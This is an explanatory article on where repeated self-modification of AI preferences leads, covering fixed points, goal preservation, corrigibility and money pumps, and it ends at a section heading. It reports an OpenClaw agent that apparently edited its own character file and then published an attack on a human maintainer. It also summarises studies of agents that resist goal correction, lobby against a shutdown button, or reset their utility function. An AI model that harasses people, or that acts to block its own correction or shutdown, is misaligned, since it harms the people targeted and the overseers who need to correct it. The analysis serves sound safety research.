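# Where repeated self-modification of preferences ends: convergence, fixed points, and agents that want to stay as they are

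## The question and the terms it needs

In repeated self-modification of preferences, an agent changes what it wants, then decides whether to change again based on its new preferences. The agent may be a person who sets out to become kinder, or a computer program that can edit its own instructions. Most people who have studied where this process ends wanted to know whether an artificial agent with good goals would keep them.

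A program of this kind named MJ Rathbun was active in February 2026. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that turns an AI model into a standing assistant. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Northeastern University, such an agent has its own files and memory and keeps running whether or not anyone is talking to it. One of the files, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character, and OpenClaw puts it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. The last lines of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begin "This file is yours to evolve", and the template instructs the agent to tell its user whenever it changes the file.

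MJ Rathbun became known for publishing an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, after he turned down a piece of its code. Willison (2026) noted the attack on his blog on 12 February. The agent's anonymous operator later released its SOUL.md, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but did not know when either had been added. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) gave a 75 per cent probability to the agent having acted without direction, either because the operator wrote a combative file or because the agent gradually made the file combative through repeated edits. He suspected a mixture of the two. He gave 20 per cent to the operator having ordered the attack and 5 per cent to a human posing as a machine. Nobody has established that self-editing produced the attack, though the permission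 to self-edit was part of the standard template.

A file like this also captures only part of what an agent wants. OpenClaw recommends keeping SOUL.md for voice, stance and style, and putting operating rules elsewhere. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment that replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original text. The agent kept showing the decisive trait. *MicroVerse* (2026) simulates a world whose inhabitants may revise a written profile of their values, moral boundaries and goals. It measures "identity drift" by comparing an agent's first profile with a later one the agent wrote, so it tracks changes in the text and not in everything the agent wants.

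Suppose, however, that a file did hold everything an agent wants. The agent reads the file, uses those wants to decide what it should say, and rewrites it. The next day, an agent with slightly different wants reads the new version and does the same. Do the changes ever stop? If they do, do all agents end up with the same wants, or does the result depend on where each one started? And what is an agent like if it reads its file and changes nothing?

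### Preferences, successors and the update rule

An agent's *preferences* are its ranking of outcomes. A *utility function* is such a ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Take an agent that gives some weight *a*, between 0 and 1, to other people's welfare and the rest to its own, so that the utility of an outcome is

(1 − *a*) × own welfare + *a* × others' welfare.

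Suppose one option gives the agent 10 units of welfare and others nothing, while another gives the agent 4 and others 20. With *a* = 0.3, the selfish option has a utility of 7 and the generous one 8.8, so the agent chooses the generous one. With *a* = 0.1, the utilities are 9 and 5.6, so it chooses the selfish one. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent calculates an option's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. For the agent with *a* = 0.3, an even chance of the generous outcome or nothing has an expected utility of 4.4, so it would choose the selfish option if that gave a utility of 7 for certain.

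An agent can use this calculation to evaluate changing itself, as it would any other option. The agent that exists after a change is the *successor*, and it helps to treat it as a separate agent that the earlier one chose to build. The *update rule* takes an agent's present preferences to the preferences it would choose to have next. For an agent with weight *a* that maximises expected utility, the rule gives next(*a*), the weight *b* that maximises EU*ₐ*(*b*). Here EU*ₐ*(*b*) is the expected utility of building a successor with weight *b*, judged by the present agent's preferences rather than the successor's. Agents that choose in some other way also have update rules, but this formula doesn't describe them.

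Applying the rule repeatedly gives the sequence *a*, next(*a*), next(next(*a*)), and so on. A *fixed point* is a set of preferences that the rule returns unchanged. A *cycle* is a sequence of preferences that the agent keeps repeating. A fixed point or cycle is an *attractor* if the process moves towards it from nearby starting points, and its *basin* is the set of all starting points that lead to it.

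### Four rules for one agent

How the process ends depends on the rule, and four simple rules show the range of outcomes. Each row of the table shows an agent that starts with a weight of 0.9.

| Rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: next(*a*) = *a* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | every weight |
| Halving: next(*a*) = 0.2 + 0.5*a* | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.463 | 0.431 | 0.4 |
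| Squaring: next(*a*) = *a*² | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0 and 1 |
| Mirror: next(*a*) = 1 − *a* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Under the identity rule, every agent is content with the weight it has, so each agent, whether selfish or generous, keeps the weight it started with.

Under the halving rule, an agent moves its weight halfway to 0.4 at each step, from above or below, so next(*a*) − 0.4 = 0.5 × (*a* − 0.4). Such an agent needs a *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. After ten steps, an agent that began at 0 and one that began at 1 are both within 0.001 of 0.4. The basin of 0.4 is the whole range, which means that every starting weight converges to 0.4.

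Under the squaring rule, an agent whose weight on others is between 0 and 1 wants to care about them less, and its successor wants to care less again. The weight 1 is a fixed point, but an unstable one, because every weight below 1 is in the basin of 0. An agent that starts at 0.99 falls to 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92. These early changes are small, but by the ninth step the weight is below 0.01.

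Under the mirror rule, each agent wants to be its opposite. An agent at 0.3 chooses 0.7, then chooses 0.3 again, and alternates between the two forever. Only an agent at 0.5 stays where it is. The cycle between 0.3 and 0.7 is not an attractor, because an agent that starts at 0.31 alternates between 0.31 and 0.69 and never gets closer to that cycle.

Whether a fixed point attracts or repels nearby agents depends on the slope of the rule there. If the slope is *s*, an agent that starts a small distance *d* from the fixed point is about |*s*| × *d* away after one step. If *s* is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the fixed point is an attractor. If *s* is greater than 1 or less than −1, the distance grows and the fixed point repels. The halving rule has a slope of 0.5. The squaring rule has a slope of 2*a* at weight *a*, which is 0 at weight 0 and 2 at weight 1. The identity and mirror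 rules are borderline cases, with slopes of 1 and −1, and under them an agent's distance from the fixed point never changes. So showing that an agent would not change itself does not show that similar agents would change into it.

Much of the dispute in this field is over which of these rules real agents resemble. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has described something close to the identity rule. His *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016) considers properties such that an AI with X₁ wants to keep X₁, while an AI with X₂ wants to keep X₂, and it takes the choice of utility function as the standard example. But he thinks people all have parts of themselves that they would change if they could, which would rule out the identity rule for humans and leave the other three open. Language models that are allowed to edit their own instructions also differ from one another. In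 the experiments in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), some stopped after a few rounds, some kept going, and one swung back and forth.

Real preferences are not a single number, and chance affects how they change, whereas under the four rules the starting value determines the whole sequence. Random nudges at each step would have little lasting effect under the halving rule, which keeps shrinking old nudges. Under the identity rule they would accumulate, and the agent would wander. Shambaugh was referring to this second pattern when he wrote of MJ Rathbun taking a random walk steered by initial conditions and surroundings. A process has *path dependence* when its endpoint depends on the order of the steps or on chance events along the way, as well as on the start. An agent may also stop before it reaches any fixed point because it has a *stopping condition*, a test for when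 its revision counts as finished. Stroganov's models could end their own runs by declaring that they had converged, which is evidence of a fixed point but not proof.

### Reflectively consistent and reflectively stable

A fixed point concerns all of an agent's preferences at once. Often the interesting question is only whether the agent will keep one property, such as honesty, whatever else it changes. Two terms cover this, and writers do not always distinguish them.

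A property is *reflectively consistent* when agents that have it approve of successors that have it too. It is *reflectively stable* when agents that have it approve *only* of successors that have it. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 10, the agent approves of building another satisficer with an expected utility of 12, but it also approves of building a maximiser, which always looks for the best plan, with an expected utility of 30. Being a satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. The agent may remain a satisficer indefinitely, or it may approve a change that makes it something else. By contrast, an agent that wants only to produce paperclips will in ordinary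 circumstances build only successors that want the same.

An agent can keep a property while its preferences keep changing. Suppose agents under the halving rule approve only of the successor the rule gives them. Then "a weight between 0.3 and 0.5" is reflectively stable, since 0.3 leads to 0.35 and 0.5 leads to 0.45. Of the agents in that range, only the one at 0.4 would leave itself unchanged. "A weight above 0.9" is neither stable nor consistent, because an agent at 0.95 chooses a successor at 0.675.

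A reflectively stable goal is not necessarily a good one. The paperclip agent's goal is as stable as any in the literature, and Arbital lists confusing "reflectively stable" with "good" as a mistake that readers may need to correct. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) treats it as an open question whether alignment, the fit between what a system pursues and what people intend, must be reflectively stable before people can safely give the system useful intellectual work.

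### What counts as a change, and what counts as staying the same

An agent that rewrites itself may get better at achieving what it wants without changing what it wants. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016) reasons that an agent whose goal is good chess should improve its algorithms so that it plays better, but should resist a change of goal because it would then play less chess. A faster search algorithm would change the agent's ability, while a new interest in draughts would change its preferences. Only a change of preferences moves the agent under an update rule.

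A change in an agent's knowledge can also look like a change in its preferences. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. When he learns that it is in box B, he asks for box B instead. An observer who saw only the requests might conclude that his preferences had changed, but he preferred having the diamond to not having it all along. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent's preferences have changed. In practice, one kind of change can also cause another, since an agent that sets out to improve its algorithms may alter its goals by mistake.

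"Staying the same" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose MJ Rathbun's file had not changed in a month. The agent may have read it each day and seen nothing to improve. In that case it had *no wish to change*, and if it judged the whole file, it was at a fixed point. Or the operator may have kept trying to edit the file while the agent kept restoring the old text, in which case the agent *resisted being changed*. Or the file may have been read-only, so the agent *could not change* even if it wanted to.

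These can occur separately. An agent under the halving rule with a weight of 0.9 wishes to change, since it would choose 0.65, but it might well resist an outsider who tried to set its weight to 0. An agent with no wish to rewrite itself might still let its maker do so, if it gave weight to the maker's decisions. And a lock on the file doesn't show what the agent would do without the lock. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argues that if a self-modification would serve a capable system's goals, the system will treat any barrier around its code as a problem to solve. He expects a built-in revulsion against self-alteration to work little better, because the system could build a separate agent to do the modified computing for it. His argument concerns changes that improve ability, but it applies to any change that an agent wants. An agent is at a fixed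 point, in the sense used here, when it has no wish to change its own preferences. Locks and resistance matter to the question mainly because they can also leave the file unchanged.

### Where the question came from

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The programmers would supply only a first definition of this, which could then produce a better one. He wrote that different starting definitions "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", or that they might all reach much the same endpoint, and he did not claim to know which.

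The best-known argument that agents would keep their preferences came a few years later, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008). Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification, though a few exceptional ones would want to modify theirs. Armstrong (2015), in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, considered agents that do change their preferences. He suggested that, rather than simply dismissing a design as unstable, one should ask "what kind of stable design would that agent converge to?" and whether the result would still have whatever made the original attractive. He started from the claim that an expected utility maximiser stays as it is, which he called "almost a theorem" before listing the conditions it needs.

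## Why an agent with consistent goals keeps them

The usual argument that an expected utility maximiser will leave its goals alone has three premises:

1. The agent judges possible futures by the preferences it has now.
2. The agent can foresee how a successor would act.
3. A successor with different preferences would serve the present ones less well than a successor that shared them.

If all of these hold, an agent that is free to build any successor will build one that wants what it already wants.

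Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a random mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it used to want. The effects of a self-modification last forever, whether it is a faster algorithm or a slightly wrong goal, so he expected capable systems to study themselves in detail before they changed anything. That study would let them foresee the effects of a change, which the argument requires. He also expected them to write their goals down explicitly, because later versions would also modify themselves and would have to know what to preserve.

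Some years earlier, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had described a design with the present-preference test and the foresight built in. A Gödel machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code and its utility function. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that rewriting now gives more utility than leaving the code as it is. The second option includes continuing to search and finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes the test is also the best one available, relative to the axioms. A rewrite that replaced the utility function would have to pass the same test, under the old utility function. The proof requirement makes the design cautious, because the machine must pass up every improvement whose value it cannot prove, and Kurt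 Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the tendency to preserve one's goals "goal-content integrity" and limited it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent that wants paperclips will drop the subgoal of buying one factory when it learns of a better one. He thought the tendency was more basic than self-preservation for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as another copy has the same goal. He concluded only that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, and that other reasons can outweigh it.

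### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems and found that it depends on how the agent calculates expected utility. At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world, picks the utility function it will use from the next step on, and then receives an observation. In a second version, it instead picks a *policy*, the rule that takes its history so far to its next action. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by making every rewrite available at every step.

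To compare actions, the agent adds the expected utility of the next step to γ times the value of everything after it. The agent's present utility function and policy are *u* and π, and its successor's are *u*′ and π′. V(π) is the value of everything after the next step if π determines the actions. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which calculate this sum differently.

| Agent | Value of an action | In words |
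|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′ + γV(π)] | Scores each step by the utility function it will have by then |
| Ignorant | E[*u* + γV(π)] | Scores the future by its present function, but assumes its present policy will go on choosing |
| Realistic | E[*u* + γV(π′)] | Scores the future by its present function, and expects the successor's policy to choose |

A hedonistic agent wants to rewrite its utility function. Utility never exceeds 1 at any step, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. An agent that switches to a function that always returns 1 gets exactly that total, so the switch is optimal, which is the theorem for hedonistic agents. The paper's example is a chess program that is rewarded for winning and finds a bug in its text interface that lets it reset its own utility function. After the reset it has no reason to play well,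 and perhaps some reason to stop anyone from undoing the change.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it predicts that its present policy will make every later choice. It provably assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in the successor they pick. Such an agent may rewrite itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues expect this mistake from designs that treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

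If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good as the first policy would have chosen, judged by the *original* utility function. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act worse after some particular observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, the successor's expected value is strictly lower than that of keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

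Suppose an agent would achieve a utility of 0.6 under its current utility function, *u*, if it kept *u*. If it switched to a function that always equals 1, it would achieve 1 under the new function but only 0.1 under *u*, because its successor would stop trying to increase *u*.

| Agent | Its score for keeping *u* | Its score for switching | What it does | What it gets, by *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
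| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Switches | 0.1 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either | 0.6 or 0.1 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps *u* | 0.6 |

The ignorant agent scores switching wrongly because it imagines that it would still work for *u* afterwards. Better foresight would not correct the hedonistic agent's error, since Everitt and colleagues note that their result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor's actions. An agent is safe from changing its goals only if it predicts its successor's actions correctly and scores that prediction by its current utility function.

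They admit that a realistic agent's good performance is close to a tautology, since they measure performance by the same function the agent maximises. Their theorem goes further than earlier work because it covers *all* optimal policies. In 2012, Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true for ignorant agents.

### As many endpoints as starting points

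An expected utility maximiser chooses its successor using EU*ₐ*(*b*), which is a realistic value. It therefore follows the identity rule and keeps its current preferences, ties aside, whether it cares about other people's welfare, chess victories or paperclips. Every consistent set of preferences is a fixed point, so an agent that starts with one stays there, and there are as many endpoints as starting points.

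The theorem covers bad goals as well as good ones, so the fact that an agent keeps its goals is not evidence that they are good. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and one of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. A realistic agent with that goal would have the same reason to resist correction as a realistic agent with good goals. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of the realistic design.

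Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" among systems that improve themselves. He reasoned that a system treats any irrationality in itself as something to repair, so agents with inconsistent preferences move towards consistency. Once an agent reaches the surface, the goal-preservation argument applies and it keeps the goals it has then. Agents on the surface can therefore have different goals. For example, a consistent egoist and a consistent altruist are both on it, and neither tends to move towards the other's goals.

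### Rewrites that cost nothing

An agent that maximises expected utility avoids rewrites that lose utility, but it has no objection to one that loses none. Suppose the agent with a weight of 0.3 on others will only ever face the choice from the earlier example, between 10 units of welfare for itself alone and 4 for itself with 20 for others. Any successor with a weight above about 0.23 picks the generous option, so the agent is indifferent between successors with weights of 0.24, 0.3 and 0.9. If it breaks the tie at random, its weight may change a lot without changing its behaviour.

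Now suppose the agent faces a different choice, between 10 for itself and none for others, or 8 for itself and 6 for others. Under the original weight, sharing is better, with a score of 7.4 compared with 7 for the selfish option. A successor with a weight of 0.24 would choose the selfish option, scoring it 7.6 and sharing 7.52. An agent that had thought this second choice possible would have foreseen the difference and rejected 0.24, however unlikely the choice was. This is why the theorem requires the agent to give every observation some probability. The only rewrites that then lose the agent nothing are those that keep its preferences the same for every choice it could actually reach. Doubling every utility is one such rewrite, since it changes no decision.

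Everitt and colleagues let their agent break ties in any way, and still find that it makes only "essentially harmless" changes. A series of these changes can't add up to a harmful one, because each new policy has to be optimal by the first utility function, not just the latest. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A later policy might act badly if an outsider forced the agent into a situation it would never enter itself.

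Strictly, the fixed point is a set of equivalent utility functions, and the agent may switch between them. Maximising utility gives it no incentive to avoid switching, because the switch doesn't affect expected utility. An engineer who wants the exact written function to survive therefore needs to give the agent a further incentive. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) develops a formal method for proving equivalences between agents that protect their utility functions. It also constructs an agent with a stronger incentive to preserve its function than the one that arises by default.

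### When the present goal favours a new one

Sometimes an agent can serve its present preferences better by changing them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, with an example. Suppose an agent can make 100 paperclips, and an attacker plans to steal 30 of them. Retaliating would lose more paperclips than it saved, so an agent that only wants paperclips won't retaliate, and the attacker knows it. If the agent visibly rewrites itself to value retribution, the attacker stays away. Under its present utility function, the rewrite is worth 100 and staying the same is worth 70. A realistic agent would make the change, and if an attack came anyway, the rewritten agent would retaliate despite the waste.

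Omohundro's later essay adds that a very poor system might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might, to avoid destruction, agree to new goals that keep some of its old ones. Bostrom mentions agents that adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will make deals with them. Both writers also describe an agent that deletes a rarely used part of its utility function because storing it takes too many resources.

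These agents all judge by their present preferences and foresee what their successors will do, but it is false in these cases that a changed successor serves the present goal worse. The theorem doesn't cover them because Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes can't depend on its utility function. An attacker who reads the agent's goals and reacts to them breaks that assumption, as does a customer who pays for a change. The theorem therefore fits an agent whose goals are private better than one whose goals others can inspect. In the deterrence case, however, the successor also has a definite utility function, so the usual argument then applies to it.

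The same assumption excludes utility functions that refer to themselves. Omohundro's example is an agent whose utility is the total time during which its stored utility function is zero. This agent does best by rewriting the stored function. He thought it an obscure design that nobody would want to build. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover more ordinary preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to become compassionate.

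Designers may want an agent that lets people change its goals, a property they call *corrigibility*. Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory. It earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car. The button is part of the reward function from the start, so pressing it changes the agent's behaviour without changing its preferences. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps. The agent can use a tenth of its production to lobby them, and it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. Holtman then varies the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5, the agent still lobbies for delay. At exactly 2 it stops lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbies for people to press the button sooner.

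A utility function that merely permits a change of goals therefore has to be balanced so that the agent gains nothing by hurrying or preventing the change. In Holtman's solution, which builds on an idea of Armstrong's, the agent calculates the balancing amount itself when the button is pressed. He proves that the resulting agent accepts correction in a large class of non-hostile environments, and that it builds only successors that also accept shutdown commands, a requirement an earlier group of designs had failed. The agent also has an incentive to protect the parts of itself that make it correctable, so it preserves its willingness to accept new goals.

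*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) generalises the approach with a procedure that turns any "basic" goal, meaning one that puts no value on its own survival, into a goal that accepts updates. Under a condition on how actions affect the world, the new agent otherwise behaves as the old one would have. These agents don't want to rewrite themselves, so they are at a fixed point even though other people can still change their goals.

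### Agents that learn what to want

A learning agent may not have a settled utility function with which to judge the future. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its user prefers tea and a 40 per cent chance that she prefers coffee. Its designers have it value a cup of tea at 0.6 and a cup of coffee at 0.4, and plan to change the value of the drink she prefers to 1 and the other to 0 once it finds out. Judged by its current values, an assistant that never learns can serve tea every day and get 0.6 per cup. One that learns will serve tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4, for an expected value of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A realistic assistant would therefore switch off its own learning. Everitt and colleagues give this as a general warning about value learning, in which an AI tries to discover what people want. They add that a realistic agent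 may also remove any built-in habit of exploring if it lowers expected utility.

The designers could instead give the assistant one fixed goal, to serve whichever drink the user prefers. Serving tea without asking is then worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 1, so the assistant has a reason to ask. Learning the answer changes the assistant's beliefs but not its utility function, a difference that matters a lot to designers.

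Many existing learning methods don't fit either description neatly. Everitt and colleagues point out that an algorithm such as Q-learning, which improves its estimates of how good each action is, doesn't modify itself in their sense, because it follows one fixed procedure for turning experience into behaviour. Their theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each rewrite would do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

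Recent work suggests that relaxing it will be hard. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers learners that revise their own learning process using limited data. A learner picks its predictions from some family of possible predictors, and a self-edit can enlarge the family. The paper proves that the learner keeps its general guarantee of being approximately right, given enough data, if and only if all the families its edits could reach, taken together, have limited capacity, which is roughly the variety of patterns the predictors can fit. An agent that exceeds the limit loses this guarantee for its predictions, including those about a successor's behaviour. It might then approve a successor that only appears to be faithful to its goals.

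*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that each edit may raise an agent's expected performance while making the agent harder to teach, until a limited amount of human feedback can no longer correct it. This could happen even to an agent with no wish to resist correction, because the problem lies in what the agent is able to learn. By contrast, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which treats agents as parts of the world they predict, sets aside the possibility that an agent modifies its own policy.

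### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the starting point of the goal-preservation argument. They distinguish *means-rationality*, choosing suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. The goal-preservation argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards.

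In the LessWrong discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies using one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She doesn't press it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is choosing something that will prevent it. Southan answers that an agent can look ahead with its current goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it happens after the agent has lost the goal.

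The critic is right about an expected utility maximiser, because such an agent ranks outcomes, and it ranks a half-painted wall below a blue one whether or not Marian still minds. Another participant made the same point with symbols. If V₀ is what the agent values now and Vₜ is what it will value at time *t*, an agent that maximises the sum of V₀ over all future times will protect its goal, while one that maximises the sum of Vₜ will want goals that are easy to satisfy. A commenter suggested that Southan and his co-authors had rediscovered this second, hedonistic agent. Southan disagreed. He claimed only that it would not be instrumentally irrational for an AI to change its goals, not that it would do so or would gain by it.

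The two sides disagree less on that narrower claim than they appear to. Everitt and colleagues also make goal preservation conditional on the agent's using its current function to judge the future, and their proof does not show that an agent must do so. An agent can be fully competent at pursuing its current goal and still be indifferent to which goal comes next. A competent agent might also fail to protect a goal that is very short-sighted. In another example from the discussion, two actions each produce ten paperclips, and one of them also replaces the agent's interest in paperclips with an interest in cakes. An agent that counts only the next ten paperclips has no reason to prefer either action, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make has an obvious reason to prefer the action that preserves its interest in them.

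*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds a different gap in Bostrom's version, which needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. Everitt and colleagues fill this gap by defining promotion in their model as raising expected discounted utility. An agent with a different notion of promotion would need a new proof.

The remaining dispute is about which kind of agent people are likely to build. One of Southan's critics expects people to build AIs that protect their goals, because humans roughly do this, current AIs seem to do it somewhat, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't. Southan called this a strong argument if a superintelligence turns out not to be wholly alien, but he noted that Omohundro and Bostrom had meant their conclusion to cover wholly alien ones too.

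## Preferences that push an agent to change itself

The goal-preservation theorem applies to agents that already maximise expected utility, and many agents don't. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong argues that an agent that does not maximise expected utility has a reason to turn itself into one that does, or at least into one that behaves as if it did. He thought this result somewhat stronger than the near-theorem that maximisers keep their goals, which comes with many conditions. For example, other agents might care how a maximiser works inside as well as what it decides, or put social pressure on it to become something else. Its own limited memory and computing power might also affect what it wants.

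An agent's reason to change its preferences comes from four axioms. *Completeness* requires it to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. *Independence* requires that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, provided the rest of the gamble is the same. *Continuity* rules out an outcome so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent that obeys all four behaves as if it maximised expected utility. One that breaks transitivity or independence can lose money or power for nothing in return, and Armstrong expected the pressure to change to grow with the number of chances to lose them. That pressure ranges from none for an agent that makes one decision in its life to a lot for one that makes trillions of related decisions.

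### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an academic who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth losing $500. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay is too large to ignore. So he pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

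An academic who knew the dean's plan might refuse to start, but foresight doesn't always help, because the dean can change the order of the offers. Suppose the dean announces that he will first offer to leave the academic with A for $20, then offer to swap A for B, and finally offer to swap A for C, stopping as soon as the academic accepts an offer. The academic reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for $20, and if he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

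Suppose the academic could rewrite his preferences. Dropping any one of the three comparisons breaks the circle, and transitivity then settles the remaining pair.

| Comparison he drops | Ranking that remains, best first | Contract he would take from all three |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Full professor |
| A over B | B, C, A | Associate professor |
| B over C | C, A, B | Assistant professor |

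Each of these rankings would stop the academic from losing money to the dean, so his wish to stop losing money does not favour one over another. His present preferences don't settle the choice either, because they form a circle among successors just as they do among contracts. He prefers the successor that would take C to the one that would take A, the one that would take B to the one that would take C, and the one that would take A to the one that would take B. He has a clear reason to change his preferences, but something other than his current ranking has to decide which of the three fixed points he moves to.

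### Remembering, planning ahead and running out of room

Armstrong proposed two ways an agent with unlimited memory and computing power could deal with this pressure. In the first, from *Model of unlosing agents* (Armstrong, 2014), the agent keeps a record of its decisions and a set of all the utility functions that would have produced them. When it faces a new decision, it considers only options that leave at least one function in the set. Among those, it picks the option that conflicts least with its original, possibly circular, preferences.

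If the academic worked like this, he would still pay to swap A for C, which eliminates every function that ranks A above C. He would also pay to swap C for B. That leaves only functions that rank B first, C second and A third, so he refuses the third swap, having lost $40. Had he started with B, he would have swapped it for A and then A for C, and would have ended up ranking C first and B last, so whichever contract he starts with becomes the one he likes least.

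A commenter on the post showed that this repair can be wasteful. Suppose someone hands the agent one of the three contracts at random and then gives it two chances to pay $1 for one it prefers. The agent pays both times and still ends up with a random contract, so it would have done better to refuse both swaps and keep its $2. Armstrong accepted this as a good reason to break circles early. Another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that an agent should look for the right utility function and maximise it, whereas this one puts consistency with its past choices above all else. Armstrong replied that the first AIs may have to act before anyone knows the right function, and that nobody could exploit such an agent in the meantime. He conceded that the method might lock in early decisions, and preferred an agent that follows it only most of the time.

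The second repair is for the agent to plan by making one "ultra choice" among complete policies. Each policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation, and the agent judges policies by their expected consequences. A single choice leaves no sequence of trades for anyone to exploit. The academic would see that he can avoid ending with A minus $20, but he would still need a rule for choosing among policies that end with A, B or C. One rule that Gustafsson considers permits all three and excludes only A minus $20.

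The academic must also stick to his policy. Gustafsson argues that this is hard to justify, because having made a plan gives the academic no reason to refuse when the dean later offers a contract he prefers. An agent that can rewrite itself can avoid this problem by making the plan and then building a successor that prefers to carry it out.

In either case the agent may end up without a utility function written inside it. Armstrong said only that the agent becomes *isomorphic* to an expected utility maximiser, meaning its choices match those of one. Jesse Clifton and a co-author make the same distinction about arguments of this type in general. The arguments show that an agent risks choosing something certainly worse if its behaviour can't be modelled as a maximiser's, but not what procedure it must use to decide.

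Real agents can't store their whole history or consider every policy. Armstrong suggested that they might make a rough version of the ultra choice, or compress a long history into a utility function that fits it, and that different limits would lead to different stable preferences. He offered no proof, but the academic's case shows how this could happen. If the academic can look ahead but remembers little, he may decide at the start to keep A. If he remembers well but can't look ahead, he buys his way to B and stays there. If he remembers only his latest trade and can't look ahead, he keeps trading in a circle, because he can't tell from that trade alone that he has been there before.

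Two of Armstrong's early findings about such endpoints were discouraging. Satisficers could turn into almost anything, and an agent that nearly maximised some utility function might become a true maximiser of a different one.

### Thresholds and penalties

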